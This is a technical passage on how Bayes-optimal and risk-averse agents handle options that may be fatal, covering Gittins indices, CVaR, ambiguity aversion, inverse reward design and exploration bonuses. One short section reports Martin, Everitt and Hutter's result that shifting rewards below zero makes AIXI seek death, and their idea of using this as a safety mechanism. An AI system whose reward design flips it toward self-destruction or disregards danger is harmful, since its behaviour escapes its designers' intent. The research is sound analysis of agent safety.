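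The best choice is the mine with the higher ratio of expected yield to the probability of breaking the machine. Suppose each mine holds 100 kilograms of gold. Each dig in Anaconda extracts a fifth of the remaining gold and has a 10% chance of breaking the machine, while each dig in Bonanza extracts half and has a 40% chance of breaking it. The expected yield of the first dig is 18 kilograms in Anaconda and 30 in Bonanza. Dividing by the chance of a breakdown gives 180 for Anaconda and 75 for Bonanza, so the owner starts in Anaconda, which is safer but has the lower expected yield. Anaconda's ratio falls as the mine empties. If the machine is still working after four digs, the ratio is about 74, which is below Bonanza's 75, so the owner moves the machine to Bonanza.

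Bellman and Lehman justified the rule by comparing the two orders of a pair of digs. Digging Anaconda then Bonanza yields 18 + 0.9 × 30 = 45 kilograms on average, compared with 30 + 0.6 × 18 = 40.8 for Bonanza then Anaconda. In either order, the machine survives both digs with probability 0.54 and, if it does, the mines hold the same amounts of gold, so later digs don't affect the comparison.

This ratio is the index with death, expressed in different units. If 1 − γ is the chance that the process ends at any step for ordinary reasons, then 1 − E[γ^τ A] is the chance that it ends from any cause before the agent retires. Dividing the index by 1 − γ gives expected reward per unit of probability of ending. In the mines, the best period to use is a single dig, because each dig leaves less gold for the next. For a new option with an unknown hazard, a longer period can be better, because surviving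 the first visit is evidence that the hazard is lower. A single visit to the lethal new option earns only about 4.6 per unit of probability of ending, while a visit followed by staying for good earns 96, compared with 100 for the known option.

In *A Generalized Gittins Index for a Markov Chain and its Recursive Calculation*, Sonin extended the index to chains in which the chance of termination depends on the state, and likewise defined it as the best ratio of total reward to the chance of termination. In related work, Presman and Sonin studied the order in which to attempt trials when each may end the whole process. In *A Gold-Mining Problem*, Sakaguchi and Hamada (2000) applied Bellman's problem to backing up a computer program and solved a Bayesian version with an unknown parameter.

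Peter Nash's generalised bandits (1980) provide another way to reach the same conclusion. In Nash's problem, each unused option multiplies the reward from the chosen option by a factor that depends on the unused option's state. Death can be represented by setting an option's factor to 1 until it kills the agent and 0 from then on, so that a fatal visit to one option reduces all later rewards from the others to zero. Nash proved that index policies are optimal for a class of such problems. Glazebrook and Greatrix (1995) recount this result in *On transforming an index for generalised bandit problems* and give a transformed version of Nash's index that is always positive and can be computed by dynamic programming. Fay and Glazebrook (1989) used Nash's result to schedule jobs that may fail in *A General Model for the Scheduling of Alternative Stochastic Jobs*.

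Semi-Markov bandits, in which one use of an option can last a random number of steps, offer a third interpretation. A use that lasts T steps multiplies all later rewards by γ^T, and a fatal use is the limiting case that never ends. According to the encyclopedia entry *Gittins index*, Cowan and Katehakis (2014) solved the problem for random durations and for discount factors that vary over time.

Scully and Terenin's version of the theorem covers lethal options. In their framework, each option may have terminal states, and the whole problem ends as soon as any option reaches one. They treat ordinary discounting as one more way for the problem to end. The possibility of death changes the values of the indices, but always choosing the option with the highest index remains optimal.

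### Where index policies fail

Other features of dangerous places do violate the theorem's assumptions. For example, the theorem doesn't allow switching costs, such as the caterpillar's walks to and from the bush. Glazebrook and Minty (2009), in *A Generalized Gittins Index*, describe finding optimal policies for bandits with switching penalties as "famously intractable".

Optional inspection also violates the theorem's assumptions. The theorem assumes that there is one way to use each option, but an agent that can either enter a place directly or look at it first has two. Scully and Terenin list optional inspection among the problems in which an index policy may perform well but is no longer guaranteed to be optimal. We can still compare looking, entering and staying away directly when there is one unfamiliar place and one known one, as in the earlier calculations, but no simple ranking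 is available when the agent could inspect many places.

Dangers are also often related. If two bushes belong to the same species, an agent that survives eating from one learns something about the other. An index computed for the first bush alone leaves out the value of that information. And a hazard may change while the agent is elsewhere, for instance if a predator moves in.

The form of discounting matters in the gold-mine problem. If the owner must stop after one more dig, keeping the machine intact is worth nothing, so the owner should choose Bonanza for its 30 kilograms, even though Anaconda has the higher ratio. Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, warned that the ratio rule does not hold in general for more complicated decision processes, and cited a counterexample by Karlin and Shapiro. Bellman and Lehman gave a similar warning. Their more general equation allows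 a single dig to take gold from both mines, which breaks the condition that an unused option stays unchanged.

The agent here also averages over its beliefs without any aversion to uncertainty, though *Gittins' theorem under uncertainty* (2019) develops a robust index for decision makers who are averse to it. None of these failures removes the agent's caution, because the Bellman equation for hyper-states still defines the optimal choice when no index does, and a fatal outcome still has a continuation value of zero. They do make the optimal choice harder to compute.

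### Harm that the agent survives

In the examples so far, the agent lost only one meal when a harmless option failed. Perhaps it accepts such gambles only because it loses so little, and would be equally wary of any serious harm, lethal or not. Keller and Rady's *Breakdowns* (2015) has a model that can test this. Its motivating example is Airbus's return to heavier nickel–cadmium batteries for the A350, after several incidents in which lithium-ion batteries were suspected of causing fires on Boeing's 787. The model is mainly about several firms learning from one another's failures, but it includes a single agent as a special case.

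The agent can run a safe machine at a known cost k per unit of time or a new machine of unknown quality. In the simplest version, a good new machine costs nothing and never fails, while a bad one breaks down at random at an average rate b, and each breakdown costs c on average. The new machine is bad with probability p. The longer it runs without a breakdown, the more likely the agent thinks it is to be good, and one breakdown proves that it is bad. If the agent tries the new machine at all, the best plan is to run it until it fails and then return to the safe one.

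An agent that considers only current costs compares pbc with k and uses the new machine when p is below k/(bc). For an agent that discounts the future at a rate ρ, Keller and Rady derive a higher cutoff:

p\* = k(ρ + b) / [b(ρc + k)]

With k = 1, b = 0.5 and c = 4, the short-sighted agent tries the machine only if p is below 0.5. With ρ = 0.01 (an effective horizon of 100), the far-sighted agent tries it at any p up to 0.981, because it can switch back. Keeping the new machine forever would have an average cost of 2p per unit of time, and being able to return to the safe machine after a breakdown reduces that to about 1.02p. Keller and Rady show that the learning benefit of running the new machine is not negative at any belief. They also treat the case in which good machines occasionally fail, so that a single breakdown is inconclusive. The optimal policy still has a cutoff in that case,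 but there is no closed formula for it.

A larger loss from each breakdown lowers the cutoff but doesn't remove this benefit. At c = 100, the short-sighted agent tries the machine only when p is below 0.02, while the far-sighted agent still tries it for p up to 0.51.

To compare this with death, we have to give the agent something to lose. Suppose it earns 2 per unit of time while it is alive, before paying for its machine, and that the first breakdown kills it. The income makes no difference to the cutoffs for survivable breakdowns, since the agent receives it whichever machine it runs. The highest acceptable probability that the machine is bad is then:

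| Effective horizon (1/ρ) | Breakdown costs 4 | Breakdown costs 100 | Breakdown is fatal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.857 | 0.109 | 0.600 |
| 100 | 0.981 | 0.510 | 0.510 |
| 1,000 | 0.998 | 0.911 | 0.501 |

The last two columns agree at a horizon of 100 because the agent's future with the safe machine is worth exactly 100 there. An expected-value agent treats death as the loss of everything it would otherwise have earned. At a horizon of 10 that loss is only 10, so the agent is much more willing to risk death than a survivable loss of 100. A large enough survivable harm can therefore deter an agent too, sometimes more than death does. But patience again has the opposite effect when the harm is fatal. As the horizon lengthens, both survivable cutoffs rise towards 1, because the loss from a breakdown is fixed, while the fatal cutoff falls towards one half.

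The fatal column is also the only one that depends on the agent's income. If the agent earns 1.1 per unit of time instead of 2, its future with the safe machine is worth 10 at a horizon of 100, so it will risk a fatal breakdown at any p up to 0.927.

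## Expected danger, uncertainty and risk aversion

An agent can pass the two-bush test and still be willing to run a machine that has a 92.7% chance of being deadly, which few people would call careful. In everyday speech, "caution" covers several attitudes. Someone may avoid a cave because it is probably dangerous (expected hazard) or because they have little idea how dangerous it is (uncertainty about the hazard). A risk-averse person may refuse a gamble even when they know the odds are favourable on average. An ambiguity-averse person may accept a gamble with known odds but refuse one with unknown odds.

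Of expected danger, uncertainty and risk aversion, only expected danger deters a Bayes-optimal agent. If a place's expected danger stays the same, more uncertainty about the danger can make the place more attractive.

### The same average hazard with different spreads

Suppose a cave kills a visitor with probability 0.1 on every visit, and the agent knows this. Its chance of surviving ten visits is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.349. Now suppose the cave is equally likely to be completely safe or to have a hazard of 0.2 per visit. The average hazard is still 0.1, but the chance of surviving ten visits is (1 + 0.8¹⁰)/2, or about 0.554.

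The chance of surviving n visits at hazard h is (1 − h)ⁿ. For two or more visits, this function is convex, so the average of its values at two different hazards is higher than its value at the average hazard. For example, lowering the hazard from 0.1 to 0 raises the chance of surviving ten visits by 0.651, while raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers that chance by only 0.241. For a single visit, the function is linear, so only the average hazard matters.

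The effect on choices is large. Suppose a safe option gives a reward of 1 per step, the cave gives r for each visit the agent survives, and γ = 0.99. The safe option is then worth 100, and visiting the cave forever at a known hazard h is worth r(1 − h)/(1 − γ(1 − h)). That is 100r at a hazard of 0, 8.3r at 0.1 and 3.8r at 0.2. An agent that thinks hazards of 0 and 0.2 are equally likely averages 100r and 3.8r to get 51.9r, about six times the value at a known hazard of 0.1.

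| Belief about the hazard (average 0.1) | Chance of surviving one visit | Chance of surviving ten visits | Lowest r at which the agent enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.349 | 12.1 |
| Spread over all values, Beta(1,9) | 0.9 | 0.474 | 5.4 |
| 0 or 0.2, with even odds | 0.9 | 0.554 | 1.9 |
| 0, or 1 with probability 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.900 | 1.1 |

The Bayes-optimal agent demands less from the lower rows, not more as an agent that dislikes ignorance would. If the cave turns out to be safe, the agent can keep using it for the rest of its life. The last row is the lethal option from the earlier sections.

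Uncertainty gives the agent a reason to inspect. If r is 2, a free inspection that reveals whether the hazard is 0 or 0.2 raises the agent's expected return from about 104 to 150. If it already knows that the hazard is 0.1, it has nothing to find out and stays with the safe option. Even a risk-neutral agent would study an unfamiliar cave, so seeing an animal do so doesn't show that it fears the unknown.

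### What survivors learn

The Beta(1,9) prior in the table expresses the earlier starting counts, one death and nine survivals, as a distribution. Its density at hazard h is proportional to (1 − h)⁸, so low hazards are the most likely. Each safe visit multiplies the density by 1 − h, which shifts the distribution further towards zero hazard. After n safe visits the predicted hazard is 1/(10 + n), which is 1/20 after ten visits, as before, and 1/100 after ninety.

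A living agent never observes its own death, so without other evidence its estimate of the hazard can only fall. If the true hazard is 0.1, about 35% of agents survive ten visits, and all of them now estimate it at 0.05.

Whether this is a flaw in Bayesian learning depends on the prior. If nature draws each cave's hazard from the Beta(1,9) distribution, the agents that survive ten visits face an average hazard of 1/20, as they estimate, because most of those in dangerous caves have died. The estimate is too low only when the prior gives too much weight to safe caves. Evidence from others can raise it again. If an agent with ten safe visits sees another animal die in the cave, and assumes that they face the same hazard, its estimate rises from 1/20 to 2/21, close to its starting value of 1/10.

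In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Martin, Everitt and Hutter proved a general version of this result. They studied AIXI, a theoretical model of a very general intelligent agent that no computer could run exactly. AIXI considers every computable environment and gives simpler ones more weight. The probabilities its environment models assign to the possible next observations can add up to less than 1, and they interpret the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies and observes nothing.

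Every risky environment has a safe counterpart that produces the same observations but never kills the agent. Each time AIXI survives a step that could have killed it, its belief in the risky environment falls relative to its belief in the safe one. If an agent initially considers a 10% risk of death per visit and no risk equally likely, it gives the risky environment a probability of 26% after surviving ten visits and 0.5% after fifty. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying tends to zero along the path it actually takes, whatever the true danger.

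The result does not cover actions that AIXI avoids. In one of the paper's examples, one action is always safe and the other is a jump off a cliff. AIXI never jumps, so it never gets evidence against the danger and can go on believing in it forever. Survival therefore makes an agent less cautious only about the risks it keeps taking.

### Setting the value of death

Martin and colleagues also show that, for an agent that maximises expected return, a shortfall in probability is equivalent to entering a lethal state with a reward of zero at every step. The agent therefore behaves as though death were worth zero, even if nobody programmed that value.

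As in the earlier examples, the effect of giving death zero reward depends on whether the other rewards are above or below zero. Martin and colleagues considered an agent that knows its environment and has at least one action whose value is not zero. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent avoids any action that means certain death. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward and all of them become negative, the agent chooses certain death whenever it can. In most reinforcement learning problems such a shift is harmless, because a shift of c changes every return by the same amount, c/(1 − γ). Here the shift doesn't apply to the reward after death, which stays at zero. A designer can prevent the reversal by including an explicit death state and shifting its reward along with the others.

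Martin and colleagues suggest that designers might use this dependence on the reward range as a safety mechanism by building an agent that would destroy itself once it became capable enough to threaten people. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous.

A designer can also set the value of death below zero. In the earlier example, the highest acceptable chance of a bad outcome was 20/(120 − D), where D is the return after that outcome. If death has a value of zero, the limit is one in six. To lower it to one in a thousand, the designer must set D to −19,880, which makes death about 200 times as bad as losing a lifetime's return from the known option.

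Such a severe penalty mostly makes the agent inspect more often. If the one-step look is available, the agent enters without looking only when the chance of death is below 0.00006, compared with 0.012 at D = 0. The highest chance of death at which it looks stays the same, because an agent with perfect inspection never incurs the penalty.

### Is the value of death already a danger term?

There is a good case that D is a penalty for danger in the ordinary sense. Changing it from 0 to −19,880 changes only how much the agent will give up to avoid dying, and leaves its beliefs and all its other rewards as they were. Leaving D at zero is also a choice, since the reward range then determines whether the agent seeks death or avoids it. Someone has to decide how good being alive is compared with being dead, because no prior over possible worlds determines this.

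The case against calling the value of death a danger term starts from the fact that every decision problem needs a value for every outcome. A meal and an empty bush have values too, and nobody calls those danger terms. The value of death applies only to the outcome of dying. The agent still has to work out from its beliefs which places are dangerous, and it receives no penalty for being near a cliff or for being unsure. For an animal whose reward is its number of offspring, zero is also a natural value for death, because a dead animal has no more offspring (though it may have helped its relatives).

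A penalty for death is most usefully counted as a danger term when it goes beyond the value of the future that the agent loses. If the rewards for living measure what life is worth to the agent, and death ends them, nothing has been added to the objective, and the agent still passes the two-bush test. A penalty of 19,880 on top of the lost future is a danger term by this definition. An agent can therefore be cautious without a danger term, but its designer may need one to get the degree of caution that people usually expect around lethal risks.

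### Averaging over the worst outcomes

Changing how an agent combines good and bad outcomes can also make it more careful. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes. At α = 0.2, the agent ranks plans by their average return over the worst fifth of outcomes. At α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary expected return.

Suppose the new option has a 10% chance of being lethal. Its expected return is 108, so a risk-neutral agent chooses it over the known option, which returns 100. The worst fifth of the new option's outcomes is half deaths and half successes and averages 60, so an agent that maximises CVaR at α = 0.2 chooses the known option.

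In this example, CVaR multiplies both of the earlier thresholds by α. At α = 0.2, the highest acceptable chance of death falls from 0.167 to 0.033, and the highest acceptable chance of an empty option falls from 0.952 to 0.190. The agent takes fewer lethal risks, but it also refuses a 25% chance of missing a single meal when success would make it better off for the rest of its life. CVaR penalizes bad outcomes in general, and here it narrows the range of probabilities in which the agent treats lethal and harmless options differently.

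Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, applied CVaR to Bayes-adaptive MDPs. They proved that the CVaR of a plan equals the plan's expected return after an imaginary adversary has changed the odds. The adversary can make bad worlds more likely in the prior and bad luck more likely within each world, but it can raise the probability of any complete sequence of events by at most a factor of 1/α. A CVaR agent with α = 0.2 that faces a 10% chance of death therefore makes the same choice as a risk-neutral agent that faces a 50% chance.

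A more pessimistic prior could replace CVaR when there is a single dangerous option, but not in general, because the adversary chooses its distortion after seeing the plan. Suppose exactly one of two burrows contains a deadly snake, and the agent thinks each is equally likely to contain it. A CVaR agent with α = 0.2 evaluates either burrow as though the snake were certainly there. No prior can make the snake certain in both burrows, since the two probabilities have to add up to 1.

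Rigter and colleagues tested their planner in two simulations, drawing the true world from the prior in each of 2,000 trials. In the betting game, the agent starts with 10 units of money and can bet up to 10 units in each of six rounds. It expects to win about ten bets in eleven but does not know the true odds, and if it loses everything it can't bet again. In the driving task, a car has to reach its destination on four types of road with unknown travel times. They compared their planner with BAMCP, the risk-neutral method of Guez and colleagues.

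| Planner | Betting: mean | Betting: worst 20% | Betting: worst 3% | Driving: mean | Driving: worst 20% | Driving: worst 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 59.4 | 17.1 | 0 | 50.2 | 21.5 | 5.6 |
| CVaR, α = 0.2 | 46.8 | 20.1 | 0 | 38.3 | 27.8 | 18.9 |
| CVaR, α = 0.03 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 29.6 | 25.4 | 23.5 |

The zeros in the first row mean that the risk-neutral planner went broke in at least 3% of betting games. It had a correct prior and took its future learning into account, and it accepted this chance of ruin because the average return was high. The most risk-averse planner almost never lost money because it hardly bet at all, and its mean return was about one-sixth of the risk-neutral planner's.

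Uncertainty about the odds hurts a CVaR agent here, although it helped the risk-neutral visitor to the cave. The chance of losing the first bet is 1/11. A loss is strong evidence that the odds are bad, so the chance of losing the first two bets is about 5%. An agent that treated the average odds as known would calculate 0.8%. Rigter and colleagues found that a method that planned with the average world made this mistake and did very badly at α = 0.03. Uncertainty affects the two agents differently because the chance of a run of one outcome is a convex function of that outcome's probability, so a spread in the odds makes long runs of both good and bad luck more common. The risk-neutral agent gains from the good runs, while the CVaR agent considers mainly the bad ones. The aversion parameter in Shen and colleagues' model of mice is a CVaR level.

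### Unknown probabilities

*Beyond Bayes-optimality* (Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes risk, where the probabilities are known, as in roulette, from ambiguity, where they are unknown. A Bayes-optimal agent is neutral towards both, because it averages over its beliefs and then acts as though the resulting probabilities were known.

Their argument that no single prior can explain ambiguity aversion goes back to the economist Daniel Ellsberg. Suppose one urn contains equal numbers of red and green marbles and another contains an unknown mixture. Green wins and red loses. Someone who avoids the unknown urn might have a prior that it is mostly red. If red now wins and green loses, the same prior makes the unknown urn the better choice. Yet in Ellsberg's examples people go on avoiding it. An agent with several priors can behave this way if it evaluates each action by the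 prior that is worst for that action:

Value(a) = min over priors of E[reward | a, prior]

Ellsberg's argument is weaker when there is only one dangerous place. A higher hazard is always worse for an agent deciding whether to enter, so the worst prior is always the one with the highest hazard. An agent with only that prior would make the same first decision as an agent that judges each plan by the worst of several priors. The two agents can choose differently in cases like the two burrows, where a hypothesis that is bad for one plan is good for another.

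Grau-Moya and colleagues changed how they trained neural networks to produce both kinds of aversion. Training a network with memory on many related tasks normally leads it towards Bayes-optimal behaviour. To produce risk aversion, they made outcomes the agent valued less come up more often in the training tasks than their natural probabilities. They proved that the agent's valuation is then approximately the mean plus β times the variance, where a negative β means risk aversion. With β = −1, agents usually chose a certain payment over a varied urn.

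To produce ambiguity aversion, they trained several networks on familiar objects. The networks agreed about these objects but disagreed about new ones, so their disagreement could signal novelty. Another network learned how to respond to that signal. In one experiment, agents moved around a grid of coloured marbles, with a reward of 1 for green and −1 for red. The network that learned to respond to disagreement also met blue marbles, which the others had never seen. If blue marbles had been bad for an agent, it later avoided grey ones, which were new to every network. Agents for which blue had been good picked up more grey marbles. The agents that avoided grey marbles also collected slightly fewer green ones because they had more marbles to steer around.

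A Bayesian agent could learn the same lesson with a prior in which unfamiliar objects tend to be alike, so if blue was bad, grey probably is too. The group of networks adds a way to detect that something is unfamiliar. Grau-Moya and colleagues connect ambiguity with the possibility that the agent's hypotheses leave out the true world. An ordinary prior can't represent that possibility because it spreads all its probability over the worlds it lists.

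*Gittins' theorem under uncertainty* extends worst-case reasoning to many options at once. Its robust index uses the best stopping rule against an adversary who chooses the least favourable probabilities from a given set. In the earlier example with a harmless new option, letting the probability that the option is bad range from 0.05 to 0.25 lowers the index only slightly, from 1.198 at the midpoint to 1.196 in the worst case. When a bad option is lethal, the same worst-case rule lowers the index from 1.02 to 0.90, so an agent whose known option gives a reward of 1 switches from trying the new option to refusing it.

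This kind of aversion has drawbacks that a single prior avoids. Choosing the option with the best robust index is optimal only in a weaker sense, because an adversary that could see every option might set the odds for one according to the state of the others. The agent's preferences can also depend on what it already has. Suppose one option will cost between 8 and 10 and another between 2 and 11. The agent compares worst cases and picks the first. If somebody promises beforehand to reimburse it with the average of the two actual costs, it picks the second. An agent that maximises expected value would make the same choice with or without the promise.

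### Marking down what is unfamiliar

*Evolving Robustness–Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* makes the penalty depend on how little the agent knows about an action. The agent computes the action's expected future value under each set of transition probabilities the posterior allows, then takes a quantile of these values. A low quantile acts as a penalty on poorly known actions and a high one as a bonus. Either adjustment shrinks in proportion to 1/√N as the number of observations N grows.

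This reverses the order of the first two rows of the cave table. At the 10% quantile, an agent with the Beta(1,9) prior treats the hazard as 0.226 instead of 0.1, and it enters only if the reward per visit is at least about 30. For a known hazard of 0.1 it requires 12.1, as the Bayes-optimal agent does. After ten safe visits it treats the hazard as 0.114, although its average estimate is 0.05. No hazard prior with the same average can make a Bayes-optimal agent prefer the known hazard.

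Because a fixed low quantile can cause the permanent avoidance described earlier, the method starts with a low quantile and raises it over time, especially for actions the agent has rarely tried. Experiments support this compromise. In a chain of six states with a large reward at the far end, an agent with a fixed quantile of 0.1 stayed near the start and collected a reward of 0.005 per step, while the adaptive agent reached the far end. In a four-by-four grid with a shortcut that led into a hole 70% or 90% of the time, a fixed quantile of 0.3 generally did better than 0.5, but 0.1 could do worse than 0.3. The holes were not lethal, since an agent had a one-in-five chance of climbing out at each step. The method targets mistakes that come from limited data, which its designers distinguish from dangers inherent in the environment.

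### A robot meets lava

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) had a posterior over the danger they were worried about and still added risk aversion. They imagine an engineer who writes a reward function for a robot that will cross grass and dirt to reach a target. She never thinks of lava, so her reward function gives it no meaningful value. The robot later encounters lava between itself and the target.

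Their solution treats the written reward function as evidence about what the engineer wanted. A possible true reward function is plausible if behaviour that follows the written one would score well on it in the environment she had in mind. Because that environment contained no lava, a reward function that severely penalises lava and one that ignores it would have produced the same behaviour there. The written function is therefore no evidence for one over the other, and the robot remains uncertain about lava.

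Uncertainty about the reward does not by itself keep the robot out of lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that maximising expected reward over a distribution of reward functions is the same as maximising their mean. If good and bad values for lava balance out, the robot treats it as neutral and drives through. They therefore had the robot sample reward functions from the posterior and choose the path with the highest worst-case reward across the sample. In tests where lava covered 5% of the map, this robot entered it less often than one that took the written reward literally, even when no input identified lava as a separate kind of terrain.

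A robot that maximised expected reward could also have avoided the lava if it had a different prior. Suppose the robot loses 2 points by taking a detour, while crossing lava either loses it 100 points or makes no difference. It takes the detour if it gives the 100-point loss a probability above 2%. Such a prior has to treat unknown terrain as more likely to be very bad than very good. Worst-case planning doesn't require this knowledge, but it can't benefit from it either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their robot would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. They expect that asking the designer will be important, which would serve the same purpose as inspecting a bush before eating from it.

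The choice of zero also matters again in worst-case planning. Shifting all the terrain measurements by a constant does not affect a robot that maximises expected reward, but it can change what a robot planning for the worst case chooses. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had to choose a reference point for comparing rewards. If they gave the starting position the same value under every reward function, a very uncertain robot would tend to stay there. Using the average terrain from the training environment as the reference point worked best in their tests, probably because the test maps were so similar to the training maps.

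*Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (2021) builds risk aversion into the reward function instead. The method infers a distribution over reward functions from human driving, then selects a single risk-averse one at the end of training. This function penalizes terrain that the demonstrations left uncertain, so the robot can avoid it using an ordinary planner.

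## What optimism bonuses keep and what they lose

Most exploration algorithms raise the estimated value of unfamiliar places, whereas risk-averse planners lower it. Full planning over hyper-states takes too much computation for most problems, and an agent that plans as though its beliefs were fixed explores too little. An optimism bonus makes such an agent explore more with little extra computation. Whether the agent still avoids lethal places depends on what the bonus replaces.

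### The missing correction

In the earlier example, a known option pays 1 per step and a new one pays 1.2 if it is good, with γ = 0.99 and a probability p = 0.2 that the new one is bad. The certainty-equivalent planner values the new option at 96 whether a bad option is harmless or lethal, so it keeps the known option, which is worth 100. The Bayes-optimal value of the new option is 115.8 if a bad option is empty but harmless and 96 if it is lethal, so the planner's estimate is 19.8 too low in the harmless case and correct in the lethal one.

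The missing amount is p × D, where D is again the return after a bad draw. This is 0.2 × 99 for an empty option and 0.2 × 0 for a lethal one. The amount depends on the value of what the agent can still do after a bad draw, which a count of past visits doesn't measure. The agent has visited neither option, so both get the same bonus. If the bonus adds B to the estimated value, the agent tries both options when B is above 4 and neither when B is below 4, so no value of B makes it try only the empty one.

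With this bonus, the agent tries the new option whenever p is below (20 + B)/120. If B is 19.8, the right amount for the harmless option at p = 0.2, the agent accepts up to a 33% chance of death. Matching the Bayes-optimal threshold for harmless options would require a B of about 94, and the agent would then accept up to a 95% chance of death.

Such an agent treats the two bushes alike at every p, so it is never cautious in the sense used here. The fixed-belief planner wasn't cautious either, since it had the same threshold of 0.167 for both options. But the bonus does remove the avoidance that had been keeping the agent alive in the lethal case.

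Designers more often add a bonus b to the reward for each visit. A dead agent makes no more visits, so a planned stay collects 100b in bonuses at the harmless option and 80.2b at the lethal one. The agent enters the harmless option when b is above 0.04 and the lethal one when b is above about 0.05. A bonus between those values gives the right choice in both cases, but a designer would have to work out the hazard and the rewards first to find that narrow range.

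### Treating the unknown as the best possible

Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002) proved in *R-max* that the best-known form of optimism is efficient. Their agent keeps a complete model of its world. At the start, every action in the model gives the highest possible reward, Rmax, and leads to an imaginary state where every action gives Rmax forever. The agent computes the best plan for this model and follows it. It corrects an action's reward after trying the action once, but it replaces the imaginary state with the observed frequencies of the states that follow only after trying the action a set number of times.

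If the highest possible reward is 1.2, the new option is worth 120 in this model, and the agent enters. It would do so whether p were 0.2 or 0.999, because R-MAX discards the hazard prior completely and doesn't use p in the calculation.

It is also slow to learn about a hazard it survives. The proof requires at least (4NT·Rmax/ε)³ tries, where N is the number of states, T is the time the best policy needs to show its long-run average, and ε is the tolerated error. With three states, T = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is about three trillion tries. Even if the threshold were only ten tries, an agent facing a 10% hazard per visit would have a 65% chance of dying before its model reflected any danger.

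Upper confidence bounds are a less extreme form of optimism, used mainly for bandit problems. In the version that Cesa-Bianchi presents in *The Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, the agent first uses each option once. From then on it picks the option with the highest value of

average reward so far + √(2 ln t / Tᵢ)

where t is the current step and Tᵢ is the number of times it has used option i. The second term shrinks as the agent uses an option and slowly grows while the agent neglects it.

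The rule was designed to limit regret, the shortfall compared with an oracle that always knows the best option (Burtini, Loeppky and Lawrence, 2015, *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit*). Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, showed that the regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of plays. Neither the rule nor the proof uses a prior. The rule tries every option once, so an agent that meets ten unfamiliar plants, each with an independent 10% chance of being lethal, has a 35% chance of surviving the first round. Because ln t never stops growing, the agent keeps returning to every option, so any option with a fixed risk of death per visit eventually kills it.

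### Bonuses on an average model

Other algorithms estimate how the world works and add a bonus to that estimate. *Approximate Exploration through State Abstraction* (2018) uses model-based interval estimation with an exploration bonus (MBIE-EB) as its simple example of the type. MBIE-EB, which has no Bayesian derivation, plans with the observed frequencies and adds a bonus of β/√n for an action tried n times.

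Kolter and Ng (2009), in *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time*, did set out to approximate Bayes-optimal behaviour. Their agent starts from a prior in the form of counts, like the nine survivals and one death used earlier, and plans with the average transition probabilities under its current belief b:

Ṽ(b, s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + β/(1 + α₀(s, a)) + Σ P(s′ | b, s, a) Ṽ(b, s′) ]

Here α₀ is the total count for an action, including the prior's counts, and H is the fixed number of steps in the planning horizon. The same belief b appears on both sides of the equation, so the agent plans as though it will learn nothing, and the bonus makes up for that.

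The bonus is the same for a poisonous bush as for an empty one because of how it is derived. Kolter and Ng first show that one more observation changes the predicted probabilities by at most 2/(1 + α₀) in total. They then prove that a bonus of 2H²/(1 + α₀) is at least as large as any benefit the Bayes-optimal agent could get from updating its beliefs. The bonus is thus an upper limit on the value of learning, based on how much beliefs can change. When a bad outcome is lethal and the first visit settles everything, learning has no value, but the bonus is just as large.

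This agent still accounts for expected danger, since its model includes the 10% hazard that those counts imply. But the bonus is β/11, and it would be the same with nine deaths and one survival. If the counts are eight survivals and two deaths, and the model counts the danger once, on entry, the new option falls short by 4 units, and any β above 44 makes the agent enter. For a horizon of 100 steps, the theorem sets β at 20,000. Kolter and Ng note that the bonus can be capped at H without losing the guarantee, but a capped bonus for a single visit still equals the most the agent could earn in its whole horizon. If the bonus for the known option has worn off, the agent enters even when death is almost certain under its own model.

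In practice people choose a much smaller β. Kolter and Ng tested a chain of five states with H = 6, where the theorem calls for β = 72, and got the best results with β = 2.5. How much avoidance remains therefore depends on how β is tuned.

Averaging the transition probabilities also distorts danger, even with no bonus, because the average model applies the hazard afresh on every visit. It treats a cave that is certain death with probability 0.1 and otherwise safe the same as a cave with a known 10% risk of death per visit. The planner therefore needs a reward of 12.1 to enter, while the Bayes-optimal agent would enter for 1.1. Some bonus is justified here, because an agent that survives the first visit learns that it can safely return.

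With traps the error goes the other way, and the average model gives too high a value. Suppose a pit has an exit that is either always open or always sealed, with even odds, and the agent gets a return of 100 once it is outside. In the average model each attempt to leave succeeds half the time, so the agent expects to get out soon and values being in the pit at about 98. The true value is 49.5, because half the time it never gets out.

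### Bonuses based on variance

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2012), in *Variance-Based Rewards for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the count with a measure of how uncertain the agent actually is. Their bonus is

β_R σ_R + β_P √(Σ σ_P²)

where σ_R is the standard deviation of the agent's belief about an action's average reward, and the σ_P are the standard deviations of its beliefs about the probability of each next state. These fall to zero as the agent becomes sure, even if the world itself is random. Unlike a visit count, the bonus is also zero for an option that the agent has never tried but is certain will kill it.

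When the agent is unsure, however, the bonus can favour the lethal option. With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, σ_R for the possibly empty option is 0.4 at p = 0.2. For the possibly lethal option, the doubt is about where the action leads, and √(Σ σ_P²) is about 0.57. The proof weights doubts about destinations γS/(1 − γ) times as heavily as doubts about rewards, where S is the number of states, because an action's destination affects all later rewards. With three states, the lethal option's bonus is about 420 times the harmless one's. But variance does not distinguish gains from losses, so the prospect of losing everything gets the same bonus as the prospect of gaining everything. If the designer represents the empty option as an uncertain destination too, the two bonuses are equal.

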